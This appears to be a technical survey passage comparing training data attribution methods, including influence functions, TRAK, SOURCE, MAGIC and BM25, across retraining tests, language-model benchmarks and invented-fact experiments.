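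TracIn and Hydra hardly gained from averaging. Neither uses the Hessian, so they make much the same mistake in every run.

TRAK gained the most. In this experiment it compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers and used no damping. Its formula resembles a regression with 4,096 coefficients fitted to only 6,000 examples, which would pick up a lot of noise. Averaging over networks with different random projections probably removed much of that noise. TRAK's 0.08 is a poor guide to how it would do with a smaller projection or more data.

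The last row of the table may look surprising, since this method uses real retraining. For every training image, it compares the average margin of the models that trained with the image and the average margin of those that trained without it. But the other images also differ between the two groups of models, and their effects act as noise. Even if training had no randomness and all effects added up exactly, 512 random halves would give an expected correlation of only about

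√( 512 / (512 + 6,000) ) ≈ 0.28

If training noise were as strong as Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, this would fall to about 0.12, close to the actual score. Retraining becomes accurate only when the number of models is large compared with the number of training examples, as in the datamodels experiments.

### Training stopped after three epochs

To test unconverged models, Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 30% of the FashionMNIST training images and replaced 30% of the training targets in the Concrete dataset with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the real ones. They then trained for three epochs instead of 20 to avoid overfitting. TracIn and SOURCE used a checkpoint from the end of each epoch.

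On both tasks, TracIn overtook influence functions, and SOURCE beat both. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, the conference version of the paper, shows these scores in bar charts, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps. Bae, Lin and colleagues report that in the difficult settings, SOURCE with one model typically beat the other methods with ten.

Unrolling predicts this reversal because shorter training leaves the parameters unsettled in more directions. Ignoring curvature, as TracIn does, is nearly correct in those directions. After correcting for momentum, the learning rate times the number of steps, *ηK*, is about 560 for the FashionMNIST network trained for 20 epochs and 28 for the one trained for three. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the parameters complete about 43% of their adjustment in 20 epochs but less than 3% in three.

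The experiment changes the data, the learning rate and the length of training together, so it can't show on its own which change made influence functions perform worse. Corrupted examples tend to have large gradients and may be harder to attribute whether or not the model has converged.

The narrowing gap between SOURCE and influence functions on linear models is clearer evidence that incomplete training alone can cause a difference. Linear models have no local minima to complicate the comparison, and the researchers retrained the reference models for each number of epochs, keeping 90% of the data in each subset.

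### The damping in the influence function baseline

SOURCE also had the benefit of better damping. The baseline used 10⁻⁸, while training implies a value of 1/(*ηK*), as discussed in the previous section. For the three-epoch FashionMNIST network, the implied value is about 0.036, or 3.6 million times the baseline's. That mismatch is 20 times as large as the one for the 20-epoch network.

The way EK-FAC measures curvature suggests why this matters. Along each direction, it uses the average squared size of the gradients, computed with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. In a direction with curvature *σ*, a typical gradient therefore has a component of about √*σ*. The product of a training gradient's component and a query gradient's component is about *σ* in size, and dividing it by the curvature gives about 1. Without damping, every direction can contribute about equally to the score,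 however flat it is. Damping of 1/(*ηK*) changes the contribution to

*ηKσ* / (1 + *ηKσ*)

For a curvature of 0.00001, this is about 0.006 after 20 epochs and 0.0003 after three. A network with hundreds of thousands of parameters has many directions with curvature this low. Their contributions could easily differ between training runs, which would explain why the baseline's scores were noisy with one model and improved so much with ten.

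Bae and colleagues did not include a baseline with damping of 1/(*ηK*), but SOURCE with a single segment is a partial substitute. It could be effective, although three segments typically scored higher. This is consistent with damping explaining part of the improvement and changes during training explaining the rest. The single-segment version is not an exact control, however, because it also averages gradients and curvature over several checkpoints.

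The other is the linear regression experiment, where SOURCE again used one segment. A linear model's squared-error loss has the same curvature at every parameter setting, so tracking changes in curvature could not have helped SOURCE. Its lead had to come from the implied damping and from averaging the training gradients over the run.

Damping also suppresses the useful information that Wang and colleagues found in the nearly flat directions, so more damping is not always better. The right value depends on how far training got, so no single setting can suit both a three-epoch run and a 20-epoch run.

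The three-epoch results are therefore strong evidence against using an almost undamped influence function on an unconverged model, but much weaker evidence against using a well-damped one. Computing the damping term 1/(*ηK*) requires only the learning rate and the number of steps, not saved checkpoints. If adding it closed most of the gap with SOURCE, SOURCE's extra computation and storage would be hard to justify for ordinary single-stage training.

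### Training in two stages

The second difficult setting trains a model on one dataset, continues on another, and asks how the first dataset affects the final model's behaviour on the second kind of data. Bae and colleagues used two tasks:

| | RotatedMNIST | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees | Cartoons, photographs and sketches |
| Second stage | Digits rotated by 30 degrees | Art paintings |
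| Epochs in each stage | 20, then 10 | 30, then 10 |
| Model | Three-layer perceptron | Pretrained ResNet-50 |

The queries were test images from the second stage. SOURCE used one segment per stage and scored only the first-stage examples. For influence functions and TRAK, the researchers used the usual workaround of pooling the two datasets.

SOURCE again did well compared with the other methods, but the tasks were hard for all of them. The bar charts in the conference version suggest that every score was below about 0.4 on RotatedMNIST and 0.3 on PACS. Even SOURCE is unlikely to rank first-stage examples reliably in a case like this.

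A one-parameter model shows what can go wrong when the stages are pooled. Suppose it first fits 100 numbers with a mean of 0, then trains to convergence on another 100 with a mean of 10, using half the squared distance as the loss. It ends at 10 whatever the first set contained, so removing a first-stage number has no effect on the final model. But for a first-stage example with the value 1, the gradient is 10 − 1 = 9, so the pooled influence function predicts that removing it would move the parameter by 9/200 = 0.045. The further a first-stage number is from 10, the larger this erroneous prediction. SOURCE multiplies the first-stage effects by a factor close to zero.

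Pooling fairly represents what someone would get from applying a standard influence function to such a model, but a stronger baseline is possible. Unlike SOURCE, the pooled influence function doesn't model forgetting or use gradients from the time when the first-stage examples were in use. An intermediate baseline could take the training gradients from the checkpoint at the end of the first stage and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. If this did nearly as well as SOURCE, most of SOURCE's advantage would come from the saved checkpoint, and the forgetting factor would add little.

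The damping problem also applies here. On PACS, the learning rate was 0.0001, or 0.001 after correcting for momentum, so the implied damping is 1,000 divided by the number of steps. Even a first stage of 10,000 steps would imply damping of 0.1, ten million times the baseline's value. The two-stage results therefore combine at least three disadvantages for influence functions, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

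### MAGIC with small removals

The largest reported gap between methods comes from MAGIC, which computes the exact derivative of one training run. Ilyas and Engstrom compared it with TRAK and EK-FAC on three tasks, using the loss as the measurement. They trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned Gemma-2B, an open language model, on roughly 300,000 instruction-and-answer examples. The queries were 50 test images, 50 text passages and 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

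When they dropped a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well. TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders of magnitude, so the researchers had to rescale their predictions to show them on the same plots. (The rescaling does not affect the LDS.)

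MAGIC's predictions are close to perfect when 1% of the data is removed and noticeably less accurate at 20%. The derivative is exact and every run uses the same seed, so the decline comes from extrapolating in a straight line from the full dataset, not from approximation error or training noise. As more data is removed, the effect of removing an example must depend more on which others are missing, because an error that scaled every prediction by the same factor would leave the ranks unchanged.

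This makes it hard to compare MAGIC with SOURCE. The SOURCE scores above come from removing half of the data, far beyond the range in which MAGIC was nearly perfect. MAGIC might still do better than SOURCE when half of the data is removed, but its score of 0.96 when 1% is removed is not evidence that it would.

#### One fixed model or the average model

A more basic problem with the comparison to TRAK and EK-FAC is that Ilyas and Engstrom scored every method against one fixed model, which is what MAGIC predicts. TRAK and EK-FAC are designed to predict the average over seeds, so they would lose points even if they predicted that average perfectly.

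The noise measurements from Vary and colleagues give a rough idea of how many. Their WikiText-2 ratio of 0.39 leaves out each seed's overall shift, so it measures how far one seed's response to the data differs from the average response. A perfect predictor of the average would then have a correlation with a single fixed model of about

1 / √(1 + 0.39) ≈ 0.85

For CIFAR-10, the ratio was 3.43, which gives 0.48. The 0.48 is probably too low because the seeds differed between subsets, so the ratio includes overall shifts that a fixed seed would remove.

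Both figures come from removing half of the data. They would be much lower for a 1% removal, where the signal is about 25 times weaker, if changing the data scattered the results unpredictably even with a fixed seed. MAGIC's near-perfect scores rule out such scatter in its own training runs, because a linear formula could not predict it. The estimates also assume that MAGIC's networks depend on the seed about as much as those of Vary and colleagues.

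Given these numbers, the fixed-model target could account for a large part of the gap on CIFAR-10, though existing methods still fell well short of 0.48. It explains the Gemma-2B result much less well, because fine-tuning from fixed pretrained weights depends less on the seed, and a good predictor of the average should have scored far above chance.

#### The strength of the rivals

Part of MAGIC's lead on CIFAR-10 comes from comparing it with influence functions that approximate the Hessian poorly, since Wang and colleagues more than doubled EK-FAC's score on that dataset by using a more accurate inverse Hessian. Ilyas and Engstrom do not state the damping they used or how many models they used for each set of scores, and both choices can change an influence function's LDS considerably.

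The networks were also modified to make training smooth enough for MAGIC. The ResNet-9 was two and a half times the normal width, had its final layer scaled down to 0.04, and used a smoother operation in place of ordinary pooling. All three methods were tested on the same networks, so this did not favour MAGIC directly, but a standard network may respond less predictably to missing data.

Even with these objections, the straight-line approximation is almost perfect for a smooth training run and small removals. Existing methods predict poorly in this setting because they use the wrong target or an inaccurate derivative, so better approximations of the derivative could help a great deal.

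MAGIC saves computation when someone wants to compare many possible removals for the same query. For a single deletion, retraining the model without the data takes less computation, because it needs one training run instead of three to five.

### Comparisons from other groups

SOURCE's inventors ran the main comparisons that favour it, and MAGIC's inventors did the same for MAGIC. Later work has reproduced some of the baselines. Vary and colleagues tested EK-FAC on GPT-2 and WikiText-2, using the Bergson library's implementation of Bae and colleagues' set-up. With ten models and five seeds per subset, EK-FAC scored 0.464, close to the 0.468 reported earlier. So the baseline's score is reproducible, at least when the settings stay the same. But the new experiment also used damping of 10⁻⁸, and Roger Grosse co-wrote both it and the SOURCE paper, so it does not test whether the baseline was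 fair. All its training runs were single-stage and of normal length.

Zhang and colleagues measured TRAK on the same language-modelling task, using 50 models retrained on random subsets, which came from dattri, another open-source attribution library. TRAK scored 0.161, far below EK-FAC's 0.464. Training noise would lower TRAK's score because this test used one model per subset instead of five, but correcting for this raises the score only to about 0.18. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the two methods' attribution scores were computed from different numbers of models.

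TRAK scored slightly higher, at 0.182, when it used GPT-2's gradients from before fine-tuning. A method that depended on the model having converged on the training data should have scored much lower. With only 50 subsets, the small difference between the two scores may be chance, but TRAK clearly lost little by using a model that had not yet trained on the data. This suggests that TRAK mostly detected similarities between texts that GPT-2 had learned to recognise in pretraining.

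Zhang and colleagues also criticise the LDS itself. They argue that TracIn and SGD-influence were designed to explain a single training run, so scoring them against an average over runs may not suit their purpose. This is the reverse of the problem with the MAGIC comparison. The mismatch probably does not explain TracIn's low LDS on FashionMNIST, though. If TracIn had captured effects specific to each run, its attribution scores would have varied between runs, and averaging them over ten runs should have helped, but the LDS rose only from 0.20 to 0.21.

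#### Attribution with a substitute model

Sometimes someone has the training data but not the trained model. Zhang and colleagues tested whether TRAK can then use a proxy model trained on the same data. The target model was a ResNet-9 that classified 5,000 CIFAR-10 images as cats or dogs.

| Proxy model | Parameters relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 1 | 0.32 |
| Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
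| Tiny ResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| Perceptron | 0.041 | 0.05 |

Proxy models worked better when their architecture was similar to the target's, and this mattered more than their size. A proxy with a similar architecture and only 1.5% of the target's parameters did twice as well as a ResNet-18 more than twice the target's size. Training the proxies to imitate the target's outputs made little difference. Two models can give similar outputs while their gradients differ, and TRAK depends on the gradients.

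### Matching the method to the training conditions

All of these tests used models that take little compute to retrain. Bae and colleagues considered only tasks whose models trained in under 20 minutes, and computing the reference outcomes for one task still took up to 210 hours. For models like these, the evidence supports the following choices.

| Training conditions | Method | Cost | Main reservation |
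|---|---|---|---|
| Convex model solved exactly | Influence function | One inverse-Hessian product per query | Predicted sizes can be wrong for large removals |
| Network near convergence, checkpoints saved | SOURCE | Six times an EK-FAC influence function, or three times for the faster version | Its rival had almost no damping |
| Network near convergence, only final weights available | Influence function with damping suited to the length of training | One EK-FAC computation, plus one training and one computation for each extra model | The best damping is uncertain |
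| Training stopped early | SOURCE | One EK-FAC computation per checkpoint, three in the tests | A well-damped influence function might come close |
| Two stages, first-stage data in question | SOURCE with one segment per stage | Gradients from the first stage and curvature from both | Every method scored low |
| One or two queries about a particular model, with few examples removed | MAGIC | Three to five trainings per query | Training must be smooth, and accuracy falls with larger removals |
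| Model unavailable, but data and architecture known | TRAK on a proxy | Training the proxy and computing its gradients | Accuracy falls sharply if the architecture is wrong |

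## Testing attribution in language models that are costly to retrain

Computing the LDS requires hundreds of retrained models, which is infeasible when pretraining a large language model and takes a lot of compute even when fine-tuning one. Researchers therefore use tests that need less compute, each of which depends on an assumption.

| Substitute | How it saves computation | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
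| Fine-tuning | Repeats only the last stage of training | A method that works on fine-tuning data also works on pretraining data |
| Small proxy models | Retrains a smaller model | A change in the data affects small and large models alike |
| Planted facts | Needs no retraining | The documents that state a fact are the ones that cause the answer |
| One extra training step | Adds a single step to the finished model | The effect of seeing a document once more shows how much the model owed to it |
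| A few targeted retrainings | Retrains once or a few times per list of documents | The effect of the removal is larger than the seed noise |

### Fine-tuning and targeted retraining

Fine-tuning a small language model takes so little compute that a full LDS is practical. *Bergson* reports scores for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, following the set-up in which Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC. MAGIC scored 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, a heavily compressed influence function designed for pretraining data.

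MAGIC's score is well above 0.85, the rough ceiling for GPT-2 models retrained with new seeds, so the models in this test were probably retrained with the same seed as the original. Sharing a seed favours MAGIC, as it did on Gemma-2B. SOURCE's lead over EK-FAC is more informative, because a fixed seed puts both methods at a disadvantage and because the comparison comes mainly from EleutherAI, which didn't develop either method.

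The same researchers applied MAGIC to a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered biosecurity knowledge out of its pretraining data. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from a dataset of hazardous knowledge, and used MAGIC to score every token. When they retrained without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most helpful, the loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. MAGIC found tokens that matter, but random removal is a weak baseline, and filtering by a list of biology terms might also have beaten random removal.

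With only a few retrainings, seed noise can also hide the effect of a removal. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 harmless conversations and 70 harmful ones. For each attribution method, they then deleted the 30 examples it ranked as most harmful and retrained. Representation similarity found the harmful examples almost perfectly, so nearly all of its 30 must have been harmful. Yet after retraining without them, the model fully complied with 74% of harmful requests, up from 60%. The most likely explanation is variation between training runs. The figures are averages over five rounds of generated answers, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not from training.

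### Small models as proxies for large ones

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether a change in the training data affects small and large language models alike. They chose ten training distributions, six from single sources such as Wikipedia, books and arXiv papers, and four from automatic data selection. On each, they trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters, giving larger models more data. They measured every model's loss on six test sets and checked how well a small model's losses predicted the largest model's across the ten distributions.

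A model with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute than the largest, usually predicted the largest model's losses well. The share of variance it explained (R²) was 0.99 on C4 (a collection of web text) and HellaSwag, 0.97 on LAMBADA and TriviaQA, and 0.89 on the Pile, but only 0.65 on SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, predicted poorly on both SQuAD and TriviaQA. A proxy did not have to be good at the task, since on HellaSwag the losses of small models that answered no better than chance still rose and fell with the large model's.

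Each R² is calculated from only ten points, and the training distributions differ enormously. A model trained only on arXiv papers will probably have a high loss on everyday English whatever its size, and one or two such extreme points can produce a high R². The result therefore supports using small models to choose between data sources more than to trace one answer to a handful of documents. The agreement was also less reliable for single test questions. It held for the great majority in HellaSwag but was much weaker in SQuAD.

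When attributing outputs to individual training examples, Khaddaj and colleagues tested proxies only on images. They computed TRAK scores on small ResNets and used them to predict the outputs of a large one. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with proxies 1,000 times smaller than the target. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the proxies were smaller still. The proxies differed from the target mainly in width, so the results fit those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that architecture mattered more than size. But on ImageNet, even the large model's own scores predicted poorly, with an LDS of 0.21, so using proxies could not reduce accuracy much.

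### One more training step on a pretrained model

Chang and colleagues pretrained an eight-billion-parameter model on C4, which contains 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Retraining it was infeasible, so they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They repeated this for the ten passages that each method ranked highest and averaged the results over 5,415 factual queries, such as which country Carleton College is in.

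They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. In one test, each method searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. The table also gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of the first sentence that states the fact. The MRR is 1 if that sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

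| Method | MRR | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings (Gecko) | 0.620 | +0.31% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| Sentences annotated as stating the fact | – | +0.52% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, but one training step on TrackStar's sentences raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as a step on BM25's, and even more than a step on the annotated sentences. The number of candidates matters a lot for TRAK, which failed here but had an MRR of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 irrelevant sentences per query to sort through, as earlier studies had.

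The extra training step suits TrackStar because TrackStar is a corrected and rescaled version of the gradient dot product. Li and colleagues showed in their experiments that a method can predict the effect of one more step well and still fail to predict other counterfactuals. The model may also have learned a fact so thoroughly from a sentence during pretraining that seeing the sentence again changes little. TrackStar's lead is therefore good evidence that it predicts the effects of further training, but only weak evidence that it predicts how the model would have turned out without those sentences.

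Checks against real retraining are rare. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes one in which small models were retrained from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked examples. The check used four test samples and a training set of about 17,000 examples.

### Invented facts with known sources

A model can learn a fictitious fact only from documents the researchers wrote. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, on invented facts and varied the number of documents that state each one.

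In the main task, each fact is about a made-up function that returns the same made-up value whatever its input. The researchers added the names of the functions and values to the model's vocabulary as new words, so pretraining could not have taught it anything about them. An AI model wrote documents about each function in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and test files. The queries use the phrase "The output of … is", which the documents avoid, and input numbers that the documents do not use as inputs.

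In some versions, every document has a matching distractor, a single line that copies the wording of the query and gives the right value, but for a different function. The score is recall, the fraction of the *N* documents stating a fact that rank in the top *N*. The table shows the results for 50 facts. Random ranking would score 0.02 without distractors and 0.01 with them.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | 50 documents, with distractors |
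|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TRAK, wider projection | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| SOURCE | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

BM25 does well because the function's name is a rare word that appears in the query and in every document about that function. The same word was available to the gradient methods, but they mostly failed to use it. In a second task, the model learned rules for sending objects to one of two queues. BM25 again scored 1.00, while no gradient method exceeded 0.32.

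Part of TRAK's steep drop in recall comes from compressing the gradients. TRAK normally reduced each gradient to 4,000 numbers, and when it kept about 127,000, recall fell only to 0.51. Every model without distractors trained for about 1,000 steps, so it saw each document 200 times when each fact had one document, but only four times when each fact had 50. Some of the decline may therefore come from fewer passes over each document rather than from repetition of the fact.

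SOURCE's low scores are weak evidence against it, because Yu and colleagues ran it on compressed gradients and left out the factor that carries an effect from one segment of training through the later ones. EK-FAC used full gradients. An influence function with the same compression as SOURCE had an average recall of 0.08, compared with 0.23 for SOURCE and 0.59 for EK-FAC.

The distractors are also less clearly irrelevant than the benchmark assumes. Each one names another function but ends in the right value after the same phrase, which could make the model more likely to give that value. Models trained without distractors answered every question correctly when they had at least five documents per fact, so the distractors are not necessary for a correct answer. But they may still influence the answer. If they do, an accurate method should give them some credit, which CATT counts as a mistake.

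Jiao and colleagues found a similar weakness when they included polite refusals of harmful requests in the training data, which look like the harmful examples but are safe. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, EK-FAC's score for finding harmful examples (the area under the precision-recall curve) fell from 0.61 to 0.33, while WildGuard's score barely changed.

### How confident predictions hide the evidence

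Yu and colleagues looked at the scores of individual tokens and found two reasons why the right documents ranked low. One is the loss. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The alternative is the negative log-odds, −log( *p*/(1 − *p*) ), which is the soft margin with its sign reversed. Their gradients point in the same direction but differ in length:

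gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − *p*) × gradient of negative log-odds

If the model has learned a fact and predicts the answer token with a probability of 0.99, cross-entropy scales that token's gradient by 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a token predicted with a probability of 0.5. The tokens that state the fact can therefore contribute least to the document's score.

The other reason is that averaging over a whole document dilutes the signal, since only a few of its roughly 240 tokens reveal the answer. Suppose a document has 200 tokens. Its answer token has a *p* of 0.99 and a log-odds score of 1, while the others have a *p* of 0.5 and random log-odds scores with a standard deviation of 0.1. With cross-entropy, the answer token adds 0.01 to the total, and the noise from the other tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.7. With log-odds, the answer token adds 1, and the noise has a standard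 deviation of about 1.4. Averaging only the ten highest log-odds scores gives about 0.29, compared with 0.21 for a document without the answer token, and the standard deviation is below 0.02. With cross-entropy, the answer token's score would not be among the ten highest.

The benchmark showed the same pattern. With 50 documents per fact and distractors, the gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01 using the usual score. Recall rose to 0.30 with the ten highest-scoring tokens, 0.35 with log-odds, and 1.00 with both. Across six methods and all the tasks, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The second task remained difficult, and the best method, EK-FAC, averaged only 0.55.

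Some of the gain with distractors is explained more simply by their length. They are only about 12 tokens long, so averaging token scores over a document favours them. Summing the scores instead raised EK-FAC's recall from 0.06 to 0.44 with cross-entropy and from 0.18 to 0.99 with log-odds. If training weights every token equally, as is common, the sum is also the right score for predicting the effect of removing a whole document.

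Switching the loss from cross-entropy to log-odds matters for the training documents. For a query with a single answer token, the switch multiplies every document's score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. A training document contains many tokens with different probabilities, so the switch changes how much each token counts. TRAK already uses log-odds gradients, but it then multiplies each document's score by about 1 − *p* to return to cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues drop that factor, as Khaddaj and colleagues had done for images because it set many scores to zero when the model was very confident.

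Influence functions are derived using the gradient of the training loss, so using log-odds gradients departs from that derivation. By the end of training, a memorised answer token contributes almost no gradient to the loss. It contributed much more before the model had learned the fact, and log-odds may help by restoring some of that earlier strength. EK-FAC may also restore some of it, because it divides by curvature, which is low for confident predictions, and this makes their scores larger. This could explain why EK-FAC did so much better than the gradient dot product when both used cross-entropy.

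### Finding the source and predicting the effect of removal

Recall on CATT measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, but not how removing them would change the model. Yu and colleagues tested the effect of removal on FTRACE-TREX, an older benchmark of real facts whose annotations mark every training example that states each fact. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned from them. Each method selected 11,522 examples to remove, as many as were annotated for those facts. The researchers retrained the model with eight seeds for each gradient method and three for the other two removals. The table shows the drop in accuracy on the 50 facts, in percentage points, compared with retraining on all the data.

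| Examples removed | Original score | Log-odds | Log-odds, ten highest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC's choice | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| TRAK's choice | 8 | 40 | – |
| Gradient dot product's choice | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| BM25's choice | 15 | – | – |
| All annotated examples | 9 | – | – |

Removing every example that states one of the facts lowered the model's performance by only 9 points. Removing EK-FAC's best selection, which contained just 28% of those examples, lowered it by 46 points. Removing BM25's, which contained 76%, lowered it by 15. A method that found the annotated examples perfectly would therefore have done badly at finding the ones the model's performance depended on. The log-odds correction helped all three gradient methods, while restricting the score to ten tokens made little difference here.

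A model can often answer a question without having been trained on a passage that states the fact. Chang and colleagues examined the passages that TrackStar ranked highest and found that many supported the answer indirectly. For example, a passage saying that a person was born in Amsterdam could help the model answer which language he speaks. Other passages mentioned only a similar name or made the answer more common overall. For facts that appeared 100 to 1,000 times in C4, about 40% of the highest-ranked passages stated the fact. TrackStar found passages stating the fact more often in larger models and later in training, so the passages that influence an answer and those that state the fact may overlap more as models improve.

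Part of the accuracy loss on FTRACE-TREX came from damage to broader knowledge. After the log-odds removals, accuracy also fell by 8 to 15 points on other facts of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces. The selected examples probably taught the model how to answer that type of question as well as the particular fact. This is a real effect of removing them, so a counterfactual test should count it. But many of those examples would not help someone who wants the source of one claim.

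Much of the disagreement about BM25 arises because some tests look for text that states a fact, while others look for text that causes the model's answer. BM25 does best at finding text that states the fact, both in the tests by Chang and colleagues and on CATT, because that text shares rare words with the query. The best gradient methods outperform it when a test measures the effect of an extra training step or of removing text from the training data.

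Jiao and colleagues found that BM25 did worse than EK-FAC even at finding sources, because their test removed the words that queries and sources would otherwise share. In half of the relevant training examples, they consistently replaced one entity with another, such as Microsoft with Google. They then asked the model about facts it had not trained on. When the model made the same swap in its answer, the supporting examples were a group of altered examples about other subjects. On a one-billion-parameter model, BM25 placed 31% of the supporting examples in its top 50, compared with 47% for EK-FAC. But their mean reciprocal ranks were almost identical (0.771 and 0.766), so BM25 was about as good at finding the first supporting example.

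BM25 is also much faster than the gradient-based methods. On CATT, it ranked the documents in a few seconds on an ordinary processor. With 5,000 documents, computing EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores took about 39 hours on an A100 graphics processor. BM25 is the better starting point for someone who only needs to find where a fact appears in the training data.
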